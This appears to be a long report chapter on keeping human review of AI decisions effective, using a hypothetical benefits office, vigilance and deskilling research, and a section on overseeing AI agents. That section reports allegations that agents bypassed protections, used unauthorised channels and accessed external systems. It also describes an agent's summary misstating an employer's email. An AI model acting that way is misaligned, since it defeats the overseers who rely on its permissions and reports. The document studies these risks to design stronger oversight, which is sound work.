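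Rare errors also make careful work harder to reward. In research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that motivating people to oversee an AI system can become more expensive as the system becomes more reliable. If the office paid a bonus for each error caught, a caseworker could earn it on one file in ten with the original model, but on only one in 33 with the improved one. The bonus would have to more than triple to make reading a file equally worthwhile. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards helped people find rare targets in the laboratory, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

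The office can anticipate this decline because it follows from a lower error rate. An early sign is that caseworkers spend less time on the refusals they confirm. In Becker and colleagues' study, participants took about 2.8 seconds to decide that no target was present when targets were rare, and 3.0 seconds when the researchers added more. Experience also makes people faster, so the office should treat shorter times as a reason to test, not as proof of carelessness.

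### Attention fades

Researchers studied fading attention before they studied rare targets. In the classic vigilance experiments, people watched for signals that appeared briefly, and they missed more when signals were rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening differs, because a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A payslip also stays on the screen, so a caseworker can't miss it by glancing away, but she can look straight at the £300 back payment and not take it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes this "looking-but-not-seeing" in people who had enough information to know that the automation was wrong.

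*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. It attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the same is true of caseworkers, shorter review sessions will help more than clearer payslips.

The timing of missed errors can suggest their cause. If caseworkers catch most seeded errors in the first hour of a session and far fewer in the third, fading attention is a more likely explanation than ignorance of the rules. With 120 seeded errors a quarter, only a large difference would be detectable.

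### Reliance grows with use

Each time a caseworker checks a refusal and finds it correct, she has a little more reason to skip the next check. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think the problem through. When it later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is a short piece for policymakers and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

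A larger experiment shows how quickly the habit can start. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assigned people to do two simple tasks either with a chatbot or alone, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, even though the chatbot made easy tasks about ten seconds slower in a related experiment. Using it also left people more convinced that it saved time. The experiment covered only one session and tasks such as adding two numbers, so it cannot establish what would happen over years of casework.

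Greater reliance on a system is sometimes justified. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from research on diagnostic automation that people generally depend on it more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement would justify. The danger is that reliance keeps growing when reliability doesn't. Kasneci and Kasneci call this excess reliance "calibration debt" and suggest that serious failures may be too infrequent to correct it. A caseworker might confirm hundreds of refusals without learning that any were wrong, because the wrongly refused applicants never appealed.

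Caseworkers' own estimates are a poor measure of how much they rely on the model. In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, people predicted they would use AI for 33% of tasks, while a separate group who could use it did so for 47%. A better sign is how often caseworkers look up a record or phone an employer before they confirm a refusal. Those checks can disappear months before a change in the hit rate becomes measurable.

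### Unaided skill declines

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can weaken operators' skills. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that could not be automated, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. Bainbridge noted that the operators of her day still drew on their experience of running plants by hand, which their successors would lack. Ironically, she wrote, the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

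The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

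The study has serious weaknesses as evidence of lost skill. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that heavier workloads or tired doctors could explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The later patients were slightly younger, but the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

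Another result in the same study points towards a general cause. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the system arrived, although that difference might be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials were already doing worse without it. But heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

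Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The margin of error allows for a moderate fall, but just excludes one as steep as the main Polish estimate. The two studies also counted different things, and larger polyps may be easier to see. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so he is unlikely to have set out to dismiss the danger.

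A Japanese study led by Okumura also found no evidence of deskilling. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), its researchers report that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept their improved performance in examinations without AI, but warn that these doctors had worked both with and without AI throughout. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one medical study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their own work as hypothesis-generating. These studies don't settle whether a few months of AI use weakens experienced doctors' skills, or what five years of it would do to a caseworker's.

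Losing a skill can also be reasonable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a job less because a tool does it reliably, and attend to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. The benefits office can let its caseworkers forget how to add up payslips, but not which payments count as income, because they need that knowledge to recognise a wrong refusal.

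People may not notice their own skills declining, as suggested by the title of *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?* The office would see the decline earliest if caseworkers gave worse answers or took much longer on cases they decide without the model.

### People return to old habits

Caseworkers can also drift back to their old habits after a new arrangement is introduced. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined the Kentucky law on release without money bail that Albright also studied. At first judges set bail quite differently, though the number of defendants released rose only slightly. The judges then gradually returned to their earlier practices. Stevenson followed one state over time, so other events may have contributed.

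The judges came to follow the tool's recommendation less, which is the opposite of growing reliance. Their return to habit was not clearly a mistake, because missed court dates and new offences had increased along with releases. But it meant that the legislature did not get the lasting change it had wanted.

In the benefits office, caseworkers who spent ten years worrying about overpayments might follow the new instruction to treat a wrong refusal as 2.7 times as bad as a wrong grant while managers talk about it, then gradually go back to asking for as much proof as they used to. Their threshold would rise but their sensitivity would not change, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both fall, for example to 40% and 1.6%. If the hit rate fell to 40% but the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, sensitivity would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.4, and the office should look instead for tiredness,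 lost skill or errors that are harder to spot.

### The model and the applicants change

Review can weaken even if the caseworkers stay the same. Suppose the software company releases an update that handles back payments correctly but misreads a new payslip format. The number of wrong refusals might remain at 100, but caseworkers would still be looking for the old kind of error. A large employer's closure could have the same effect if hundreds of applicants had redundancy pay, which had rarely appeared in the model's data.

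The seeded cases could conceal this. If they still contained mostly back payments, caseworkers might keep catching 60% of the seeded errors but only 30% of the real ones. The office therefore has to regularly replace some of its seeded errors with kinds it has recently found through appeals or blind second reviews.

The office can't rely on caseworkers to report that the model has got worse, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned that the AI had deteriorated. The office can instead watch for changes in the reasons for successful appeals, in the mix of applicants, or in how often caseworkers' own income figures differ from the model's. The company should also have to announce every update before installing it, so that the office knows the date and can compare results before and after.

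### Experienced staff leave

A review team can catch fewer errors over the years even if no reviewer gets worse, because recruits replace experienced staff. Suppose all four caseworkers on a team decided claims for years before the model arrived and catch 60% of errors, while recruits who have only ever confirmed or overturned proposals catch 40%. If a recruit replaces one experienced caseworker each year, the share of errors the team catches falls by five percentage points a year, reaching 40% after four years. By then, nobody on the team has ever decided a claim unaided. Bainbridge feared a similar loss of experience in control rooms.

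The 40% figure is invented, and recruits might do better. But they can't count on learning from the model. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI, up from 31.9%. When they later worked without it, they did no better than at the start, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase, so the result is uncertain. A simple early sign for the office is the share of its reviewers who have regularly decided claims without a proposal.

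### Savings come out of review time

Offices usually buy a model to save money, and an obvious way to do so is to reduce the time caseworkers spend confirming refusals. Cutting the average from ten minutes to eight would save 33 hours a month. The savings would appear in the next budget, but the office would not know that caseworkers were missing more errors unless it tested for them.

A falling override rate can even seem to justify the cut in review time. Caseworkers now override 105 refusals a month. If time pressure makes them more reluctant to object, and their hit and false-alarm rates fall to 40% and 1.6%, they will override about 54. A manager could take this as evidence that the model had improved and needed less checking, and cut the time again. Spatola makes the related point that in organisations under pressure, time shortages and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine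 acceptance. The budget can give an early warning, because any plan that counts reviewers' hours as a future saving puts the review at risk before caseworkers change their behaviour.

### Testing for a decline

To find out whether caseworkers have become worse at catching errors, the office has to compare two periods. The number of seeded errors it needs in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [H₁(1 − H₁) + H₂(1 − H₂)] / (H₁ − H₂)²

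where H₁ is the earlier hit rate and H₂ is the lower one that the office wants to be able to detect. The figure 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a change when there is none at 5%. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that if the hit rate really has fallen to H₂, the office has a four in five chance of finding out.

For a fall from 60% to 40%, the square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, and the squared difference is 0.04. The result is about 94.1, so the office needs 95 seeded errors in each period. If caseworkers caught 57 of the first 95 and 43 or fewer of the next 95, the office should conclude that they had become worse at catching errors. At 28 minutes a file, each round takes about 44 hours.

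Smaller declines take far more work to detect. A fall from 60% to 50% would leave ten more people a month wrongly refused, but detecting it requires about 385 seeded errors in each period, or 180 hours of work a round. The office's usual 120 errors a quarter are enough to detect the larger fall across all applicants but not within each group, because with 60 errors per group, only a fall of about 25 points or more would be reliably detectable.

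The office should compare each quarter's hit rate with the rate from a fixed starting period. If it compared each quarter only with the one before, it would probably miss a decline of five points a quarter, even after a year had taken the rate from 60% to 40%. It should also divide a single pool of seeded cases between the periods at random, because a harder set in a later period would look like a decline in the staff's performance.

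After an update, the office will want results quickly. At 40 seeded errors a month, reaching 95 takes about ten weeks. If the detection rate fell to 40%, nearly 50 more people would be wrongly refused in that time. The office could fit all 95 into two weeks, but then about one file in six would be a test, compared with one in 26 normally. People find more errors when there are more to find, so caseworkers might do better during the test than in ordinary weeks, and the results would be comparable only with those of an earlier concentrated test.

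### A maintenance routine

The table sets out a routine for the office. The hours shown are in addition to the 167 that caseworkers spend on review each month, and exclude time spent preparing seeded cases.

| Measure | In the benefits office | Extra hours a month | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without the model | Caseworkers decide 50 applications a month with no proposal on the screen | 8, if each takes ten minutes longer | Proposed for industrial operators and for endoscopists |
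| Rotation | No more than an hour of review at a time; three months a year on new claims or appeals | None, if other work fills the gaps | Proposed here; airports limit screeners' time at the X-ray screen |
| Feedback on seeded cases | 40 a month, with the answer shown at once and a third of the errors replaced each quarter | 19 | Yes, in laboratory searches for letters and weapons; airports use a similar system |
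| Retest | 95 seeded errors after every model update or a rise in caseload of more than a fifth | 44 for each extra test | Proposed; the calculation is standard |
| Protected budget | Review time is a separate budget line that managers can't count as a saving | None | Proposed |
| Expiry date | Use of the model ends each 31 December unless a named senior manager justifies it again | About 3, averaged over the year | Proposed |

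Feedback on seeded cases has the best evidence. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and slowing down their responses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned immediately whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms, which in the benefits office could easily cancel out the gain.

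Becker and colleagues compared two ways of adding targets. They gave 52 students a single batch of extra searches halfway through, much as Wolfe had done, and gave another 50 students extra targets mixed in with the ordinary searches, as the office does with its seeded cases. Both groups found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra targets were of that kind. This is the strongest reason for the office to vary its seeded errors. The researchers concluded that people improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

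The mixed version of the experiment added 50 extra targets to 250 searches, which raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. The office's planned 40 seeded errors a month would raise the share of wrong refusals only from 10% to about 13%. To match the experiment, the office would need 200 a month, which would take 93 hours. At 40 a month, seeded cases would mainly measure reviewers' performance, though they might also make reviewers more alert.

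Working without the model is more popular than the evidence for it justifies. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. But the Polish doctors were doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The stronger argument for the 50 applications is that they let the office see whether its caseworkers can still decide a claim without the model, and give recruits their only experience of doing so.

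The table doesn't list training as a separate measure because training has a poor record on its own. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias, including teaching people about it, prompting them to verify the automation's output, and exposing them to its failures, had little success. New caseworkers still have to learn the benefit rules, but telling experienced ones every year to stay alert is unlikely to achieve much.

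The expiry date is meant to prevent the model's use from continuing just because nobody has decided to end it. To renew it, the senior manager would have to produce the current hit and false-alarm rates, show that review still does more good than harm at the ratio of 2.7, and confirm that caseworkers still have ten minutes a file. Renewal could become as routine as confirming refusals, particularly if the office could no longer manage without the model. The 50 unaided applications can also be used to check for this dependence. If caseworkers need 40 minutes for a claim that used to take 20, the manager will know before December that the office has to rebuild its staff's skills before it can let the model's use expire.

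## Moving a review arrangement to another setting

Suppose the neighbouring town with many self-employed applicants and no access to tax records copies the benefits office's whole arrangement, including the model, the screen, the job terms and the average of ten minutes a file. The model gets 250 of its 1,000 proposed refusals wrong there, compared with 100 in the first office. Caseworkers catch only 20% of the errors, because most files contain nothing that would reveal them. As in the first office, they overturn 5% of the correct refusals.

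### Why the second office may not notice

The second office's caseworkers correct 50 wrong refusals a month and overturn about 38 correct ones, so review removes about 12 errors, compared with 15 in the first office. About 237 errors remain in the second office, compared with 85 in the first, even though the arrangement works almost as well there when judged by the number of errors removed.

Other figures a manager might look at are just as misleading. Suppose 40% of wrongly refused applicants appeal successfully in the first town, but only 10% do in the second, which has no free advice service.

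| Each month | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 105 | About 88 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 57% | 57% |
| Errors removed by review | 15 | About 12 |
| Successful appeals | 16 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals left | 40 | 200 |
| Total errors left | 85 | About 237 |

The first four rows look alike, and the harm appears in the last two, which the office can fill in only if it has measured the model's error rate and its own caseworkers' hit rate locally.

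Most of the extra errors come from the lower hit rate. If the second office's caseworkers caught 60% of the errors, about 137 would remain. The worse model accounts for about 52 of the extra errors and the weaker review for 100. Telling caseworkers to object more readily would not make up for the weaker review, because their sensitivity is only about 0.8, compared with 1.9 in the first office. To catch 60% of errors at that sensitivity, they would have to overturn about 29% of the correct refusals, or 218 a month. They need better files to catch more errors without overturning so many correct refusals.

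Abolishing the second office's review would also be a mistake. If a wrong refusal is 2.7 times as bad as a wrong grant, correcting 50 wrong refusals easily outweighs creating 38 wrong grants. But the office's system still wrongly refuses 200 people a month.

### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues call this kind of mistake the portability trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). People fall into it when they reuse a solution designed for one social context without understanding how it may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers learn early that good code is reusable, and machine learning encourages reuse by grouping problems by type of task. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all classification problems, so the same method seems to suit all three.

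To make a system fair in a particular court, according to this argument, designers have to take account of how that court's judges and rules work. The better they do this, the less the system suits anywhere else. Selbst and colleagues add that this can happen even between two courts that use a tool for the same purpose. Statistical techniques for adapting a model to new data are of limited help, because they treat a change of context as a change in the data's patterns. In the second town, such a technique might adjust the model for irregular incomes, but it would not give caseworkers access to tax records.

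Selbst and colleagues were writing about fair algorithms and offered an argument without measurements. It applies at least as strongly to human review, which depends even more on local people and institutions. Call workers in Allegheny County caught some of their tool's errors partly because they could look up a family's history themselves, but another county could buy the tool without having those records.

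### Eye screening in Thailand

People with diabetes can go blind if damage to the retina isn't detected early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google developed a deep-learning system to detect this damage in photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

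Before the system was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and usually emailed the normal-looking images in batches to an ophthalmologist, who replied in one to two weeks. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but not to grade its severity. Some hoped the system would improve their readings, or help them convince doctors who dismissed their opinions.

The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, a sensible precaution against wrong answers. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. According to *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the work by Beede and colleagues, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the photograph showed no disease. Nurses lost time retaking and editing images.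 The system also needed an internet connection to process them, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

When an image is rejected, a person has to take over the case. If a specialist works in the same building, the patient may lose half an hour. In these clinics, the patient could have to travel and miss a day's work. The benefits office would face a similar problem if the model could not read 200 of 1,000 applications. At 28 minutes each, those files would take 93 hours, more than half the time caseworkers now spend on review.

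The system's accuracy held up better than the arrangements for using it. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial with 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, in which the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. It detected 91.4% of such cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reread the images. A comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), still listed slow internet connections, the lack of shared electronic records, and trouble with cameras and their operators as problems without validated solutions.

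The trial's safeguard may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Regional specialists reread every image, but routine screening exists largely because there are too few specialists to do that. A programme that used the model without the rereading would have a different arrangement from the trial's.

Beede and colleagues explain how a transfer can fail even when the model gives accurate answers, and how a precaution that protects patients in one setting can burden them in another. They did not count missed disease or compare the clinics with a place where the same system worked smoothly, and their interviews and observations can't establish how often a transfer fails.

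### Police officers and judges

Professional habits also differ between workplaces. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, drew on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court in the United States. In both places, supporters of predictive tools described them as more objective and efficient than human discretion. Many of the intended users resented the tools because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. Some were deliberately slow to use the tools, while others obscured the data that the tools relied on. Brayne and Christin concluded that the tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation without eliminating it.

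If the second town's caseworkers see the screen as a way for managers to watch them, they might enter whichever income figure avoids a discrepancy with the model. The office would then have a complete log of figures that mean very little. Copying the first office's rule against targets for agreement might not help if staff remember managers breaking earlier promises.

The fieldwork covered two organisations with different tools and did not measure whether resistance made decisions better or worse. It mainly shows that similar resistance can develop in very different professions, but other workforces may react differently. The Polish job centre clerks seem to have done the opposite, following a system that many of their offices considered useless. Even people in the same profession can differ, as Kentucky's judges did from county to county in Albright's study.

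### The same advice for different people

Experiments can keep the task and the advice the same while varying the people. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the instructions described that source's testing and training as either extensive or still under way. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

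When the recommendation came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had failed every practice round changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

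Two offices with different staff could therefore rely on the same model to different degrees. But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Despite its size, the experiment can't show whether people in Japan, for example, rely on AI more than people in France, because the analysis adjusts for differences between countries and does not report a rate for each. A short online survey about aircraft also doesn't show how officials in either country would treat a real applicant.

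A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8% of cases and the others in 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often.

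The description of the adviser also affected the two groups differently. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For the matched civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. A warning that a system is still being tested could therefore protect people in one workplace and have almost no effect in another.

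The follow-up's explanation is that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more discerning, but the comparison can't prove it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets were also far better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, which is little better than guessing. Adjusting for such a large difference may not remove its effect. Whatever the cause, an office that adopts another office's screen can't assume it will get the same hit rate.

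### Listing what the first office relied on

Before the second town uses the model on anybody, it should write down the conditions that make review work in the first office and whether each will hold locally. Someone from the second town should watch the first office's caseworkers and note every record they open and every call they make, because experienced staff may not think to mention them.

| What the first office relies on | In the second town | Will it hold? |
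|---|---|---|
| National benefit rules | The same rules | Yes |
| A screen that shows the payslip and the model's figure | The same software, but many applicants have no payslips | Partly |
| Applicants with regular wages | Many self-employed applicants | No |
| Access to tax records | None | No |
| Caseworkers who decided claims before the model arrived | Two of the four have done so | Partly |
| An average of ten minutes a file | The same, although irregular incomes take longer to check | Doubtful |
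| Managers who treat a wrong refusal as the worse mistake | Managers still worried about a recent scandal over overpayments | Doubtful |
| Wrongly refused applicants who appeal | Few do, and no free advice is available | No |

Of these conditions, only the national rules clearly hold in the town. The town could most easily reproduce the conditions it can buy or copy, but the 60% hit rate depends mostly on the others. It could already decide to postpone the purchase until it has access to tax records.

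### Testing without affecting applicants

The next step is a silent run, in which the model processes real applications but caseworkers decide as before, without seeing its proposals. A senior caseworker then thoroughly checks 100 of the proposed refusals, requesting tax records for the purpose. If 25 are wrong, the model's error rate is probably between 17% and 33%, so the town can rule out the 10% that the first office found. At the first office's pace, the checks would take about 22 hours.

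The silent run also shows how many mistakes caseworkers make on the same applications without the model. If they get 15 of the 100 wrong, they do better alone than they would by reviewing the model's decisions, which would leave about 24 errors. The town should make this comparison before it replaces its current process.

A silent run can't measure the hit rate, since caseworkers have no proposals to review. To measure it, the town needs a rehearsal with fictional cases, in which no letter can go out. Suppose it prepares 93 wrong refusals and 279 correct ones, so that a quarter are wrong, as in the silent run. At 28 minutes for a wrong refusal and eight for a correct one, reviewing them all takes about 81 hours. Caseworkers catch 19 of the wrong refusals, a hit rate of about 20%, and overturn 14 of the correct ones, or about 5%.

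The fictional files must be as incomplete as the town's real ones. If the same caseworkers were tested on the first office's seeded cases, which contain clear payslips, they might well catch 60% of the errors. That would confirm that they can read a payslip, but it would show little about how well they review files from applicants who don't have one.

These results leave some doubt about whether review reduces the total number of errors. At a hit rate of 20%, review reduces the total only if the false-alarm rate is below about 6.7%, and the estimates from the rehearsal range from about 2% to 8%. But the hit rate is probably no higher than 29%, so caseworkers would miss at least seven in ten wrong refusals. People may also behave differently when they know a case isn't real, so the town would have to measure both rates again during the first months of live use.

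In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede similarly recommends that developers of medical systems evaluate them in real clinics and involve clinicians and patients before wide use. For that reason, the Thai fieldwork took place alongside a trial. A test on stored photographs could have measured the system's accuracy, but not what happened to patients whose images it rejected.

### Deciding after the test

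One of the town's options is to get access to tax records and repeat the rehearsal. If the hit rate rose to 60%, about 137 errors a month would remain, a large improvement but still far more than in the first office.

The town could also use the model only for applicants with a single employer. Suppose they account for 400 of the 1,000 proposed refusals, and the model gets 40 of these wrong. If caseworkers can check those files as well as their colleagues in the first office do, they will correct 24 of the wrong refusals and overturn 18 right ones, leaving 34 errors. Caseworkers would decide the other 600 applications without a proposal from the model. At 20 minutes each, those would take 200 hours, raising the total from 167 hours a month to about 267. The town would therefore lose much of the time saving that made the model attractive.

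The town could instead decide not to use the model. The purchase price and the first office's success are both poor reasons to go ahead. The town should write down in advance which results would lead to each choice, as with the first office's targets.

### What a provider can promise

The software company can tell the second town how often the model was wrong, for which applicants and when. It can promise to announce updates, keep usable logs, show the original documents on the screen, and allow a silent run before the town commits. It can't honestly promise that caseworkers will catch 60% of errors, because the first office achieved that figure with its own staff and records.

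Selbst and colleagues explain why even a well-tested guarantee may fail once people use the model. A company might promise that a court's racial disparities will stay below a certain level if judges apply the company's thresholds for low, medium and high risk. If a judge follows the recommendations only some of the time, the effective thresholds change and the promise may no longer be true. If she departs from them more often for one group, the promise may be meaningless. A provider can therefore describe its model's outputs with some confidence, but not the decisions judges make with them.

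Only the deployer can give caseworkers access to records, enough time and real authority. It also has to decide which mistakes are worse. Selbst and colleagues contrast a tool that screens job applications with one used in criminal justice. If the tool wrongly lets a weak candidate through, the employer can still reject them at the interview, whereas a defendant wrongly labelled dangerous may remain in jail. The second town can't assume that the ratio of 2.7 applies there either. If it recovers overpayments by cutting a family's later benefits, a wrong grant does more harm there, so the ratio should be lower.

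The AI Act divides duties roughly this way, giving design to the provider and staffing to the deployer, but some of the work needs both. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over time, and compliance oversight to enforce laws and contracts. When a caseworker corrects one refusal, that is real-time oversight, while noticing that the model repeatedly misreads self-employed incomes and having it retrained is systemic oversight. If caseworkers record their corrections only in the town's files, the company may never learn about the pattern. The contract should specify which corrections the town will share, in a form that protects applicants' privacy, and how quickly the company must respond.

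Without such an agreement, each side can rely on the other. The company's manual requires human oversight, and the town's impact assessment says the company has validated the model. Both statements may be true even if nobody has measured how many errors the town's caseworkers catch.

### When the model becomes an agent

Changing the system under review can also put a review arrangement in a new setting, even within the same office. Suppose the first office replaces its model with an AI agent, a system that can take many steps and use other software without waiting for instructions each time. The agent requests records, reads documents, emails employers, calculates income, and drafts both the refusal and a summary for the caseworker. Although the staff, applicants and rules stay the same, the caseworker's job changes more than it would if she moved to the neighbouring town.

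She could approve every step. If each application takes 12 steps, 1,000 proposed refusals require 12,000 approvals. In the 167 hours available, she and her colleagues would have 50 seconds for each.

Approving each step also makes errors a smaller share of what caseworkers check. Suppose every step is 99% reliable and errors are independent. About 11% of applications will contain at least one error, since 0.99¹² is about 0.89, but only 1% of steps will be wrong. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Even if caseworkers kept their 60% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, they would stop 72 of the 120 wrong steps and 594 of the 11,880 correct ones. Some of those interruptions would only cause delay, but caseworkers who see that nearly nine in ten of their objections are mistaken will probably object less often.

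Another option is to review only the finished refusal, but then the caseworker may depend on the agent's account of its own work. With the old model, the applicant supplied the payslip, so the caseworker had evidence that the system had not produced. Suppose an employer replies that a £300 payment was a one-off, and the agent summarises this as "employer confirmed income of £1,450". The summary gives her no reason to object. If 60 of 100 wrong refusals depend on a fact that the summary omits or misstates, even a careful caseworker who reads only the summary can catch at most 40.

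The office therefore needs to keep the evidence separate from the agent's description of it. An ordinary program could copy the employer's email and the payslip directly to the reviewer's screen. She could still enter the applicant's regular income before seeing the agent's figure, and each claim in the summary could link to the line in the evidence that supports it. These measures follow from the argument about evidence, but the experiments on scoring tools did not test them with agents.

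She also needs fewer, more important approvals. The agent could read permitted records without asking, but it would need approval to refuse an application or to contact an employer, since contact may reveal that somebody has applied for a benefit. If it proposed 300 emails a month and each took two minutes to check, the checks would take ten hours. Caseworkers would still have more than nine minutes for each refusal.

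### What the British regulator expects of agents

On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents and set out its current expectations. According to Legal 500, an organisation must consider the whole workflow when it assesses whether a decision is solely automated. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. For example, a caseworker who approves an email to an employer has not decided the application. Even a caseworker who approves the refusal may not know about the records that the agent did not request.

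The ICO recommends that reviewers have the authority to change the outcome, enough training to understand the system, and a chance to weigh the factors the system relied on. It also wants people to be involved at critical moments and organisations to keep logs that let them reconstruct what happened. The logs should record the agent's actions directly, because a summary the agent wrote afterwards could repeat the mistake under investigation.

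Approval protects applicants only if the agent can't act without it. The ICO said it had made enquiries with some leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute after allegations that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed external systems. The allegations don't concern benefits software, but they are a good reason to enforce approval through access controls. For example, an email system that won't send a message until a caseworker releases it is a stronger safeguard than an instruction telling the agent to ask first. The emerging measures the ICO mentions include limits on access and human approval for high-risk actions.

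Agents also complicate the division of responsibility between provider and deployer. Some developers told the ICO that they were legally responsible for personal data only during development, maintenance and security work, and that other organisations were responsible after that. The ICO replied that whoever sets an agent's protocols, permissions and access controls may take on responsibility for the processing. If the software company decides which records the agent can open and when it must ask for approval, the company may share duties that the benefits office had when it used the old model. The contract should specify who sets each permission and who can change it.

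The guidance is not yet final. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says the ICO expects to publish it in spring 2027. Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, advises consumers to check what an agent can do without asking and reminds them that they can start with its most limited mode. His article is about personal assistants, but the advice also suits a benefits office, which could begin with an agent that only gathers documents and add other powers one at a time after testing each.

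The tests need new errors because the old seeded cases show whether caseworkers notice a back payment on a payslip, not whether they notice that a summary misreports an employer's email. The office should rehearse with fictional cases in which the documents are clear but the agent's account omits or contradicts them, and record how often caseworkers open the originals. Until it has those results, it should treat the 60% hit rate as applying only to the old model.

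## Overseeing the reviewers and stopping a system that review cannot make safe

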